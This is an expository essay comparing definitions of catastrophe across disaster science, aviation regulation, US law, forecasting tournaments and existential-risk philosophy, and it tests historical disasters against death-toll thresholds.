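# What counts as a catastrophe: global or local, sudden or gradual

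## What a definition of catastrophe has to settle

Most people who use the word would agree that a catastrophe is an outcome so bad that it should be set apart from ordinary harm. Risk researchers, disaster scientists, philosophers, legislators and AI companies draw the line in different places, and where they draw it affects funding, research and legal duties.

In one invented case, an airliner crashes and all 200 people on board die within a minute. In another, the harvest fails several years running in a poor district of a million people, and hunger and disease kill tens of thousands. It is not obvious which is the catastrophe, or whether both are.

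Aviation engineers would call the airliner crash a catastrophe. The US Code of Federal Regulations, *14 C.F.R. § 25.4*, defines a "catastrophic failure condition" as one that would result in multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane. Hunger analysts use the word differently. Their standard scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), has two names for the worst of its five phases, as the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) explains. A household is in "Catastrophe" when it has an extreme lack of food or other basic needs even after trying every way of coping. An area is in "Famine" when at least 20 percent of its people have an extreme lack of food, acute malnutrition reaches 30 percent, and two people in every 10,000 die each day. In the district of a million, 200 people would die each day at that rate, as many as in the crash, for as long as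 the rate held.

Someone who thinks of a catastrophe as sudden will pick the crash and call the famine a crisis, while someone who counts the dead will pick the famine. A philosopher who worries about the survival of humanity may accept neither. The *Definition* of disaster from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) could count both as disasters, since it covers serious disruption of a community or society "at any scale" and includes transport accidents among its examples of sudden disasters and drought among its examples of slow ones. All these people could agree on every fact about the two cases and still differ over which features of a bad outcome should count.

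### Hazard, event, outcome and risk

Part of the confusion arises because people use the same word for the cause of a harm, the event, the harm itself and the chance that the harm will happen.

A hazard, in UNDRR's *Definition*, is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption, such as drought. A hazardous event, in UNDRR's *Definition* (2017) of that term, is a hazard occurring in a particular place during a particular period, such as one year of failed rains in one district. The outcome is what then happens to people, which also depends on local conditions. The same drought may kill nobody in a district with full granaries and a working government.

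Risk is the possibility of the bad outcome. The usual shorthand in disaster research, given on PreventionWeb's *Hazard* page, is that risk equals hazard times exposure times vulnerability, so the risk is zero if any of the three is zero. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) apply the same division to threats against humanity, and suggest that vulnerabilities and exposures may contribute more than hazards to the collapse of a complex system such as civilisation. If they are right, a list of hazards such as asteroids, viruses and warheads is a poor guide to where catastrophes come from.

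The aviation rule is about risk. It classifies a failure as "catastrophic" by what it would do if it happened, so an engineer's analysis can list a catastrophic failure condition for decades without anyone dying from it.

Specialists, too, sometimes write "risk" when they mean the catastrophe itself. Convergence Analysis, a research group, collected examples from writing on existential risk, the possibility that humanity goes extinct or otherwise loses most of the value its future could have had. In one, two researchers wrote that each pandemic of a certain kind had a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk". Read literally, this means the chance of a chance. Later reviewers pointed out that any global pandemic carries some risk of extinction, so the researchers can hardly have meant that only a few do. Presumably they meant a one in ten thousand chance of causing an existential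 catastrophe.

A catastrophe also does not have to be a discrete event, though people often assume it does. Failed harvests, rising prices and outbreaks of disease can together amount to a famine, even if none of them is a famine on its own. Convergence Analysis observes that discussions of existential catastrophe tend to focus on events with a fairly clear start and end, and with destruction that people notice as it happens.

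### Five ways in which bad outcomes differ

*Scope* is who suffers the harm: one person, a group, a nation, everyone now alive, or future generations as well. *Severity* is how badly each of them suffers. An airliner crash and a famine differ greatly in scope, but the severity is the same for those who die.

*Reversibility* is whether the victims, or those who come after them, can recover. A district's population can recover after a famine, but a language will probably not come back if the famine killed its last speakers.

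*Tempo* covers how fast the harm begins, how long it lasts and when it becomes irreversible. These can vary independently, since a harm may begin in a day and last a century, or build up for decades and become irreversible before anyone notices. *Concentration* is how far harms strike many people together instead of separately, and it is easy to confuse with tempo. If 200 people die in 200 car crashes over a year, each death is sudden but the deaths are scattered. In a famine, the deaths come slowly but fall on the same villages and families.

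These five do not include probability because it is a property of risks rather than of catastrophes. A famine's likelihood does not affect how bad it would be if it happened.

### Bostrom's grid

The best-known attempt to classify harms by such features is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). It describes a risk's magnitude by its scope, intensity and probability, and sets scope against intensity in a six-cell grid. Scope is personal, local or global, and intensity is "endurable" or "terminal". Victims of an endurable harm can recover or find ways of coping. A terminal harm kills them, or cripples them irreversibly so that they have far less chance of living the sort of life they aspire to.

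Bostrom's examples of personal risks are the theft of a car, which is endurable, and a fatal car crash, which is terminal. His local examples are a recession in one country, which is endurable, and genocide, which is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is his example of a global, endurable risk. He marked the cell for global, terminal risks with an X and called those risks existential.

A harm can be terminal in Bostrom's sense without killing anyone, and his examples include a lifetime prison sentence and permanent enslavement. Endurable harms can still be monstrous. He counts a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, as global and endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. He adds that the same events could be local and terminal for persecuted ethnic groups, much as a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan could be for the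 cities it hit. How an event is classified therefore depends on whose harm one is asking about.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom revised the grid to have five levels of scope and three of severity, which he had previously called intensity.

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | One original Picasso painting destroyed | Destruction of cultural heritage | X (existential risk) |
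| Trans-generational | Biodiversity reduced by one species of beetle | Dark age | Aging |
| Global | Global warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Ephemeral global tyranny |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Car is stolen | Fatal car crash |

Trans-generational harms affect numerous generations, and pan-generational harms affect all or almost all future generations. A "crushing" harm causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. Bostrom notes, but does not explore, two possible extensions. Scope could extend to cosmic harms, which destroy the potential for intelligent life in the entire part of the universe we can reach, and severity could extend to "hellish" harms, which are worse than death.

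The revision changed the test of severity as well as the number of cells. In 2002 the test was whether humanity would recover, so a short-lived global tyranny counted as endurable. In 2013 the test is quality of life, and "ephemeral global tyranny" is in the crushing column, presumably because it ruins the lives of the people under it, regardless of what later generations do. The scope axis now covers much of how long a harm lasts. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, objects to combining space and time on one axis. Torres also separates harm to every member of a species from harm to the lineage itself. Aging, for example, eventually kills nearly everyone who escapes other causes of death, but humanity carries on.

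Neither version has an axis for tempo. Duration is included indirectly, through the generations on the scope axis and the word "permanent" in the definition of crushing, but speed of onset is not included. The airliner and the famine could share a cell, local and crushing, although one took a minute and the other took years. Bostrom does consider speed in the 2002 paper, after the grid, when he sorts existential risks into types. Two of these types belong in the same cell, marked X: "bangs", relatively sudden disasters that end intelligent life from Earth, and "whimpers", in which a later civilisation gradually but irrevocably loses the things we value.

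Bostrom's classification also has no axis for concentration, or how close together the deaths occur, and his 2013 paper seems to contain the reason. It assumes, as a simplification, that the value of lives adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life of given length and quality has the same value whenever it occurs. On those assumptions, 200 deaths in a minute are the same direct loss as 200 deaths scattered over a year, and concentration could matter only through side effects. Anyone who believes that losing many people together is worse in itself has to reject at least one of these assumptions.

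Other critics object to the ranking. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, complains that Bostrom sets the bar for existential risk unnecessarily high and puts historical violence on a planetary scale in a lesser category. Bostrom had partly answered this in advance by writing that calling a global risk endurable does not mean it is acceptable or not very serious. But he also wrote that the worst disasters in history, including the two world wars and the black plague, are "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. The complaint is stronger against that sentence than against the grid, which puts genocide in the same column as extinction.

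### Global, collective, sudden

Definitions now in use differ on whether the harm must be global, whether it must be collective, and whether it must be sudden. The grid helps with the first question, since it allows for terrible harms at every level of scope and leaves open which of them count as catastrophes. It does not settle whether the harm must be sudden.

The question about collective harm is harder to state precisely, because "collective" has at least three meanings and writers seldom say which one they intend.

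- It can mean *affecting humanity as a whole*. Bostrom uses almost these words when he describes an existential risk as one that imperils "humankind as a whole". In this sense the question is close to asking whether the harm must be global.
- It can mean *striking many together*, which is a matter of concentration. An air crash is collective in this way, and the same number of separate car crashes is not.
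- It can mean *destroying a group as a group*. What is lost is then a people, with its language and institutions, over and above the lives of its members.

These meanings don't always apply to the same cases. Aging affects all of humanity, but it kills people one by one and destroys no group. The airliner's passengers die together, but their deaths endanger neither humanity nor any people. A small nation can disappear over several generations through scattered deaths, flight and enslavement, without many people dying on the same day. Bostrom's definitions are ambiguous about this last kind of case. In 2002 he defined intensity by how badly each individual in the group would fare, but his example of a local terminal harm was "the annihilation of a people", which he said had happened to several Indian nations. If some members survive and live tolerable lives elsewhere, the harm is terminal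 for the people but not for each individual.

### What a definition is for

Some disagreement about the word is harmless, because people want definitions for different jobs.

Bostrom offers the rule of reducing existential risk first as "an aid to prioritisation". A category for that purpose should pick out the harms that, on his view, outweigh all others, so its usefulness depends on the view of value behind it. Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant approach in the field defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value, on grounds they call techno-utopian. A reader who rejects those grounds has little reason to rank harms in Bostrom's order.

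Study and measurement need a different kind of definition. UNDRR's vocabulary came from a working group that the UN General Assembly set up to develop indicators of progress in reducing disasters, so it has to cover small disasters as well as large ones. It also has to fit around other branches of law, so its concept of a hazard leaves out armed conflict, which international humanitarian law covers. Strictly speaking, then, a famine that an army causes by siege does not result from a hazard. This exclusion is sensible for the UN but would be bizarre in a general theory of catastrophe.

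Forecasters often define a catastrophe by a number of deaths because they need a threshold that anyone can check afterwards. The term "global catastrophic risk" doesn't provide one. According to the review *Extinction of the human species* (2025), it still lacks a single crisp definition and generally refers to serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. Two forecasters could therefore agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether the damage was serious enough to count.

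Other definitions trigger action. UN News explains in *What is famine?* that the phases of the hunger scale inform decisions about where and how best to intervene. In aviation, US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance in *AC 25.1309-1B* uses the severity class of a failure to determine how improbable the manufacturer has to show it to be. The earlier FAA circular *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) said that catastrophic failures, the worst class, should be "extremely improbable". Bostrom's threshold would not work for this purpose, because no single crash threatens humanity and so no aircraft failure would count as catastrophic. Nor would the FAA's threshold suit a philosopher studying threats to humanity, since it would place the loss of one airliner in the same class as human extinction.

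## How large and how fast a global catastrophe must be

Most writers agree that a global catastrophe is one whose harm is serious on the scale of the whole world. They disagree about how much harm is enough, how to measure it, and whether it has to happen within a set time. Depending on the criteria, the twentieth century had half a dozen global catastrophes or none.

### Definitions without a number

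Richard Posner, then a US federal judge, wrote one of the first general treatments of catastrophe, *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He focused on events that bring "utter overthrow or ruin" to the whole world rather than to one locality or region. He chose these on cost-benefit grounds, because they could directly or indirectly threaten human survival. He also used "catastrophe" for events that people think very unlikely and that would do harm so great and sudden that it would seem like a break with everything before it.

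Posner's definition of catastrophe therefore includes both suddenness and low probability. Including low probability is awkward, because it implies that a pandemic would stop being a catastrophe once epidemiologists came to expect it. Seth Baum (2009), in a review of a later book on the subject, instead describes global catastrophic risks as risks of the highest magnitude, whatever their probability.

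The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, also defines a global catastrophic risk without specifying a death toll, sum of money or time period. The Act, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, describes such an event as serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Because the definition concerns harm to civilisation, an event could qualify by wrecking trade, government and communications even if it killed fairly few people.

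An earlier version, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), also covered events that would "destroy" civilisation. The enacted text drops that word, which probably makes little difference, since anything that destroys civilisation also harms it significantly. The change to the definition of "global catastrophic and existential threats" matters more. In the Senate's text, these were threats that could seriously harm or destroy civilisation at the global scale, or lead to extinction. The enacted text omits "at the global scale" and includes any threat that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from an older law about systems vital to the United States. Read literally, then, it would count an attack that destroyed only the American power grid as a "global catastrophic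 and existential threat". Congress is unlikely to have intended this, because the Act has a separate term, "catastrophic incident", for disasters that cause extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption "in an area".

The Act's examples of threats may also indicate how fast a catastrophe must be. They include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and "sudden and severe changes to the climate". They do not include gradual warming, although the list is not necessarily complete.

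The United Nations uses a different term, "complex global shock", for an event that severely disrupts the lives of a significant proportion of the world's population and affects several sectors, such as health, food and finance. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the term in a 2023 policy brief, and member states adopted a version of it in the 2024 Pact for the Future. Under the Pact, the event must also harm a significant proportion of countries. An event can qualify without causing any deaths, but not if the harm stays within one sector, however severe it is. The brief's examples included Covid-19 and the rise in living costs in 2022. The term was meant to help governments agree on when a joint response is needed, and they might well agree that both of these events needed one even if they could not agree on a list of global catastrophes. Armed conflict is not by itself a complex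 global shock under the Pact, though its wider effects may be.

Most researchers have used similar language. In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, a recent survey of the field, Jehn, Engler and colleagues found 3,437 documents in a large database that mention global catastrophic or existential risk. They report that common definitions require either that "a significant fraction of all humans" die or that people's well-being fall badly across the world. Even without a number in these definitions, the field grew from around ten documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. They also found that work in most of the field's branches links back to the founding texts, one of which did offer some numbers. The links probably exist because people cite these texts for their definitions.

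### Ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars

Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in their edited collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, define a global catastrophe loosely, in the usual way, as serious worldwide harm, but they set two bounds. A disaster that killed 10,000 people or caused 10 billion dollars of economic damage, such as a major earthquake, would not qualify. One that killed 10 million people or cost 10 trillion dollars, such as an influenza pandemic, would qualify, even if some region of the world escaped. They leave the definition vague between these bounds, saying that a precise cut-off "does not appear needful at this stage".

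Their reasons for using such a broad category are practical. Someone who studies one danger at a time may focus too much on whichever one has caught the public's attention, or may recommend a precaution that reduces one risk and increases another. The dangers also share causes and effects. A large asteroid, a supervolcano and a nuclear war would all throw soot and dust into the atmosphere, and in many kinds of disaster much of the damage comes from the breakdown of social order that follows. A category used for this purpose can have an imprecise boundary, since nobody's funding or legal duty depends on whether a given event falls just inside it.

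Readers nonetheless tend to make the book's definition more exact than it is. Baum reports that the book defines global catastrophes as events causing "roughly 10 million deaths" or 10 trillion dollars in damage, or more. Those figures are the editors' upper bound, where they thought a case became clear, but Baum's version makes them the minimum. A war that kills five million people is a borderline case under the original definition but not a global catastrophe under Baum's.

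Financial losses alone can meet the test. At both bounds the ratio is a million dollars for each death, although Bostrom and Cirkovic do not present it as an exchange rate. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas later estimated that the financial crisis of 2007–09 cost the United States between 6 and 14 trillion dollars in lost output. If the higher figure is right, losses in one country alone exceeded the 10 trillion dollar threshold and made the crisis a global catastrophe under this test. Unless someone adjusts the threshold for inflation, it also becomes easier to meet each year, because 10 trillion dollars buys less than it did in 2008.

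The definition has no time limit. Bostrom and Cirkovic expected no globally catastrophic risk from climate change for several decades, but they include it because emissions accumulate over many decades or centuries. Their "very partial" list of past global catastrophes includes both fast and slow ones: the 1918 influenza, the two world wars, the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, "Stalinist totalitarianism", and the epidemics among native Americans after Europeans arrived. They say that how many more belong on the list depends on how one classifies and separates "various misfortunes and chronic conditions".

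An event can be on the list of global catastrophes without being worldwide. The Taiping Rebellion of 1851–64 and the Great Leap famine both took place in China, and they are listed because of how many people died. The Nazi genocides are also listed, yet the book's version of Bostrom's grid puts genocide in the local row, outside the area marked for global catastrophic risks. A death toll of 10 million and harm to a large part of humanity are separate tests, and an event can pass only one of them.

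### A tenth of humanity

*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report published by the Global Challenges Foundation, covers events or processes that would kill about a tenth of the world's population or have a comparable impact. Because this threshold is a share instead of a fixed number, it rises with the population, from about 740 million deaths in 2016 to about 820 million in the mid-2020s. The later figure is some eighty times the death toll that Bostrom and Cirkovic thought clearly sufficient.

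The words "or processes" cover harms that build up slowly, and "comparable impact" covers a collapse or tyranny that kills fewer people. The second phrase makes the definition fairer but much harder to apply, since someone has to decide what is comparable to 740 million deaths. The report's own use of the phrase seems generous, since it mentions the 1918 influenza as a global catastrophe while giving the death toll as up to one person in twenty, half the stated share.

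The Forecasting Research Institute needed more exact definitions when it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Specialists in nuclear, biological and AI risks took part alongside "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the organisers paid for good performance. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the results, a catastrophe meant an event that killed more than 10 percent of the population within five years. Extinction meant a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent.

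The tournament's definition counts only deaths. A nuclear war that killed 5 percent of humanity and destroyed most of the world's industry would not qualify as a catastrophe, and neither would a world dictatorship established without bloodshed. The deaths must also fall within five years. A pandemic that killed 11 percent of humanity in one winter would qualify, but a war that killed 1.5 percent every year for ten years would not, because it would kill about 15 percent in all but never more than 7.5 percent in any five years.

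### Seven disasters and three thresholds

The table below compares seven real cases against three tests: 10 million deaths, the death of a tenth of humanity, and the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. The figures are rounded, and some are very uncertain.

| Event | Deaths | Share of world population | Share of the affected population | Duration | 10 million deaths | A tenth of humanity | A tenth within five years |
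|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 25–50 million in Europe; world total unknown | Perhaps 10–20% | 30–60% of Europeans | About 7 years in Europe, with later waves | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| Depopulation of the Americas after 1492 | About 55 million | About 10% | About 90% of native Americans | A century or more | Almost certainly | Borderline | No |
| 1918 influenza | 17–100 million | 1–6% | Same, as it spread worldwide | About 2 years | Yes | No | No |
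| Chinese famine, 1959–61 | 15–45 million | 0.5–1.5% | 2–7% of China | 3 years | Yes | No | No |
| Rwandan genocide, 1994 | 0.5–1 million | 0.01–0.02% | About three quarters of Rwanda's Tutsi | About 100 days | No | No | No |
| Covid-19 | 7 million reported; 15–25 million or more excess deaths | 0.1–0.3% | Same, as it spread worldwide | About 3 years as a global emergency | Depends on the count | No | No |
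| Tobacco | Over 7 million a year | 0.09% a year | Up to half of users who do not quit | More than a century so far | Yes, about every 17 months | Not so far | No |

The medieval figures are the least reliable. Historians' estimates of Europe's losses in the Black Death range from about a third of the population to about 60 percent, the figure Ole Benedictow defends. In 2022, Adam Izdebski and colleagues compared pollen records from across Europe and found signs of heavy losses in some regions and little or none in others, which is evidence against applying the highest estimates to the whole continent. The plague also killed many people in the Middle East and North Africa, but there is no reliable count for most of Asia. Perhaps 440 million people were alive in the 1340s, so a tenth of humanity was about 44 million. On the highest estimates, Europe's losses alone could have reached that number.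 On the lowest, almost half of the 44 million deaths would have to have occurred elsewhere. Some estimates of the share of humanity killed are close to a tenth, while Astral Codex Ten gives a fifth for both the Black Death and the Mongol conquests.

The estimated death toll in the Americas after 1492 depends mostly on how many people lived there in that year. Alexander Koch and colleagues (2019) combined regional estimates to get a population of about 60 million, which had fallen by about 90 percent by 1600. Earlier estimates ranged from the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber's 8.4 million in 1939 to Henry Dobyns's 112 million in 1966. If Kroeber was right, the death toll was below 10 million, but few scholars now defend a population figure that low. The losses also had several causes that made one another worse, including smallpox, war, enslavement and hunger, and an estimate for any one of them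 would be smaller.

The most often repeated estimate of deaths from the 1918 influenza is 50 million, from Niall Johnson and Juergen Mueller (2002), who warned that the true number could be twice as high. Peter Spreeuwenberg and colleagues (2018) estimated about 17 million. Estimates for the Chinese famine depend on how much researchers trust the official records and how many people they think would have died anyway in those years. Many are near 30 million, and the historian Frank Dikötter's is 45 million. Demographers also think the famine prevented or delayed about as many births as it caused deaths, and none of the three tests includes those births.

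Human Rights Watch estimated that the Rwandan genocide killed at least half a million people, about three quarters of the country's Tutsi. The United Nations has used a figure of 800,000, and the Rwandan government more than a million. The verdicts in the table are the same under any of these estimates.

Even for a disaster as closely monitored as Covid-19, whether the death toll reaches the 10 million threshold depends on how deaths are counted. Governments reported about 7 million deaths from the disease, which is below the threshold. The World Health Organization (WHO) instead compared all deaths in 2020 and 2021 with the number expected in normal years, and found an excess of about 15 million. The excess includes people who died because hospitals were full, as well as infected people who were never tested. Estimates that cover more of the pandemic exceed 25 million.

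The tobacco death toll is also an estimate. Nobody can say which smoker's heart attack was due to smoking, so epidemiologists compare death rates among smokers and non-smokers to estimate how many deaths smoking caused. WHO's total of more than 7 million deaths a year includes over a million non-smokers exposed to second-hand smoke.

### Why the verdicts change

Replacing a death count with a share of the world population changes the results most. Six of the seven cases pass the count test, if one accepts the excess-death figure for Covid-19, but at most two pass the share test. The 1918 influenza, the Chinese famine, Covid-19 and tobacco all fail it. The two that may pass are the oldest, partly because far fewer people were alive then. Ten million deaths were more than 2 percent of humanity in the 1340s and are about 0.12 percent today.

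Whether to count deaths or measure the share of the world's population killed depends on what a global catastrophe is supposed to threaten. The count is right if the concern is the loss to each person who dies, which is as great in a world of 8 billion as in a world of 440 million. If the concern is whether societies can still grow food, keep order and recover, the share is more informative, because the survivors have to do the work. Even then, the share killed in a region may be a better measure than the share killed worldwide. A fourteenth-century town's ability to bring in its harvest depended on deaths in its own region, and deaths on another continent made hardly any difference because there was little long-distance trade.

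Measuring deaths as a share of humanity also has a drawback, because it can make almost any modern disaster look small. The highest death tolls for all seven rows, including a fifth of the people then alive for the Black Death, 100 million for the Americas and tobacco's toll since 1900, add up to less than 820 million, which is a tenth of humanity today.

The loss of nine tenths of the population of the Americas after European contact fails the test only because it took longer than five years. Koch's 55 million deaths were spread over about a century, which averages half a million a year, or half a percent of humanity every five years. The losses were uneven, but even the worst known episode, the Mexican epidemic of 1545–48, was too small to qualify. It killed an estimated 5 to 15 million people, at most about 3 percent of the world's population.

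Whether the Black Death meets the five-year test depends partly on whether one treats it as one event or several. Astral Codex Ten doubts that anything in recorded history would meet the test, because both the plague and the Mongol conquests were spread over a few decades. That seems fair for the Mongol conquests. But the plague's first wave killed most of its victims in Europe and the Middle East between 1347 and 1351, and if the high estimates for those regions are correct, it could have killed a tenth of humanity in five years. The plague lasted decades only if one also counts later outbreaks, or earlier ones further east.

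The time limit may exist to exclude ordinary deaths rather than to require suddenness. About 60 million people die every year from all causes, so a tenth of humanity dies roughly every thirteen years without any catastrophe. A short window excludes these deaths crudely, by setting the threshold above the number of people who would normally die in that time. Counting only excess deaths, as WHO did for Covid-19, excludes them directly and isn't biased against slow harms, but it requires an estimate of how many people would have died anyway, which is guesswork over a century. Forecasters also have a reason to prefer a short window, because a question about a process lasting 150 years won't be resolved in time to reward anyone for getting it right.

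Tobacco shows how much the time limit matters. With no limit, it passes the 10 million test about every 17 months. WHO once projected that it could kill a billion people this century if trends continued, more than a tenth of everyone now alive. But in five years it kills about 35 million, or 0.4 percent of humanity. People who find it absurd to call smoking a global catastrophe may be reacting to its slowness, or to the fact that smokers die separately and many of them chose to smoke, and a numerical threshold is no help in separating these reasons.

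The Rwandan genocide fails every test by a wide margin, although it took only about 100 days and was among the most destructive events in the table in proportion to the group attacked. This is a defect in a definition of *global* catastrophe only if people treat "not a global catastrophe" as "not a catastrophe". A test that required the deaths of a tenth of the affected population within five years would include Rwanda and the Black Death, and would probably exclude the Chinese famine if the whole country were counted. But someone would have to decide which population was affected. That is easy for Rwanda, because the killers were targeting the Tutsi. For the famine, it could be China, its rural population or the worst-hit provinces, and the percentage who died would rise with each narrower choice.

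### Whether any threshold is arbitrary

One objection to all these cut-offs is that nothing important changes at them. A pandemic that kills 9.9 percent of humanity is much like one that kills 10.1 percent. Bostrom and Cirkovic avoid the problem by declining to name a cut-off, which was probably the right decision for a book of essays.

The usual defense of a fixed threshold is that forecasts and laws need one. This is convincing for forecasts, because the estimated risk depends heavily on the definition. With a threshold of 10 million deaths, there have been at least five global catastrophes since 1900: the two world wars, the 1918 influenza, the Great Leap famine and, if excess deaths are counted, Covid-19. A forecaster who expected the rest of this century to resemble the last would consider another almost certain by 2100. The superforecasters' estimate of 9 percent is for a kind of event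 that may never have happened. Neither figure is very informative as "the risk of a global catastrophe" unless its definition is given.

Whether a law needs a precise threshold for catastrophe depends on what the law does. The 2022 Act seems to work without one, because its main effect is to make officials assess the risks and report to Congress every ten years, and nobody is fined for crossing a threshold. But the officials must still decide what counts as significant harm to civilisation before they can estimate its likelihood. The U.S. Senate's version would have required expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, and two teams of experts could have produced very different estimates by using different thresholds. Where a law imposes duties or penalties, as some AI laws do, the people subject to it have a stronger claim to know the threshold in advance.

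The need for a threshold does not justify any particular one. If the required share of deaths is lowered from 10 percent to 5 percent, the 1918 influenza qualifies, but only on the highest estimates. At 1 percent it qualifies on nearly all of them, and the Chinese famine is borderline. At 12 percent, the deaths in the Americas probably no longer qualify. These changes mostly affect cases close to the threshold, where the historical figures are too uncertain to support a firm verdict anyway. Choosing between a count and a share, or between a five-year limit and no limit, changes the result even for cases far from the threshold. Tobacco's toll is either far above the threshold or far below it, depending on which kind is used. Those choices reflect a view about what makes a disaster terrible, so a forecaster or legislator who makes them owes the public a better reason than the need to pick a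 number, which only explains choices like 10 percent over 9.

Forecasters can also use several thresholds instead of one. Insurers commonly estimate the probability that losses will exceed each of a series of amounts. A tournament could similarly ask for the chance that an event will kill 1, 5 or 10 percent of humanity, each within one, five and twenty years. Readers could then apply whichever definition they preferred. The extra questions would mean more work for participants, many of whom already found the tournament exhausting, and would require more estimates of very small probabilities, which people make badly. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction, those who answered in odds gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages.

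## Existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's future

A threshold of 10 million deaths, or of a tenth of humanity, measures a catastrophe by how many people it kills. Philosophers who write about existential catastrophe mostly measure it by the future humanity loses. By that measure, human extinction is far worse than a disaster that kills almost everyone.

### Parfit's comparison

The best-known argument for this view comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, in a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he says most people believe the opposite.

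Counting only deaths would reverse Parfit's ranking. With today's population of about 8.2 billion, a war that killed 99 percent would kill about 8.1 billion people, and killing everyone would add only the remaining 82 million. Parfit based his ranking on what the survivors could do. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and he expected the Earth to stay habitable for at least another billion years. The survivors' descendants could rebuild in that time, but if nobody survives, none of those later generations will exist.

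Bostrom estimates the loss at about 10 million billion (10^16) lives of normal length, assuming that a billion people could live on Earth at a time for a billion years. The death of a tenth of humanity today, some 820 million people, would be less than a ten-millionth of that. He also gives vastly higher estimates, which assume that people settle other parts of the universe or that minds run on computers, but the argument holds without them.

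Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors recover. If the 82 million and all their descendants lived at subsistence level until the species died out, the war that killed 99 percent would have destroyed nearly as much of humanity's future as the war that killed everyone. The comparison therefore supports a category wider than extinction, and most later definitions try to describe that category.

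Parfit seems to have been right about what most people believe. *The psychology of existential risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) surveyed 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British students, using a slightly altered version of Parfit's three outcomes (Schubert, 2018, *Psychology of existential risk*). Participants thought that humanity needed to prevent its own extinction, but they did not find it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which people could recover. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species. Perhaps people think of animals as a species and of humans as individuals, which would fit Parfit's guess that the individual deaths hold their attention. A survey can't settle which difference is greater, but this one suggests that most people disagree with specialists about which difference matters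 most.

### From extinction to lost potential

The simplest definition equates existential catastrophe with the extinction of the human species. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that the extinction must be premature, since humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down. The end of *Homo sapiens* also need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the species evolved into something else, or gave way to other beings with as much intelligence and capacity for well-being. Nor would it be a catastrophe if the Earth became uninhabitable after people had settled comfortably on other planets. Greaves therefore revises the definition to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

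Even the repaired definition can identify the wrong event as the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, although most of the damage happened when the regime took power. Greaves adds cases in which humanity survives for its full natural span but in a much poorer state. A war or pandemic might leave a small population that never regains advanced technology, or extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

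Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, a risk is existential if it threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He divides the possible outcomes into four classes using the idea of "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

- *Human extinction*: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
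- *Permanent stagnation*: humanity survives but never reaches it, because civilisation collapses for good, collapses again each time it recovers, or levels off.
- *Flawed realisation*: humanity reaches it in a way that wastes most of the possible value and that nobody can put right. In one of Bostrom's examples, machines without consciousness replace people, and nobody is left to enjoy the wealth they produce.
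- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity reaches it with good prospects and later ruins them.

If humanity achieves a reasonably large part of its potential and then dies out because the universe can no longer support life, Bostrom calls that an existential success.

Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe more briefly in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's future, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He saw no need to mention extinction, because an extinct species has no potential. "Humanity" is again shorthand, and Ord says he does not mean to exclude the value of the environment or of other animals, in a passage quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*. He dates the catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may be long before the suffering begins.

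It is less clear how much potential must be lost. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, but says that after an existential catastrophe "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains", though there may be a remote chance of recovery. Convergence Analysis worried that readers would take "destruction" to mean complete destruction, and proposed "the vast majority of humanity's long-term potential" instead.

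The word "potential" is a bigger problem for the definition than the threshold is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already described a world regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. Excluding this case from existential catastrophes would leave out something that people should avoid for exactly the same reasons. But if it is included and humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent.

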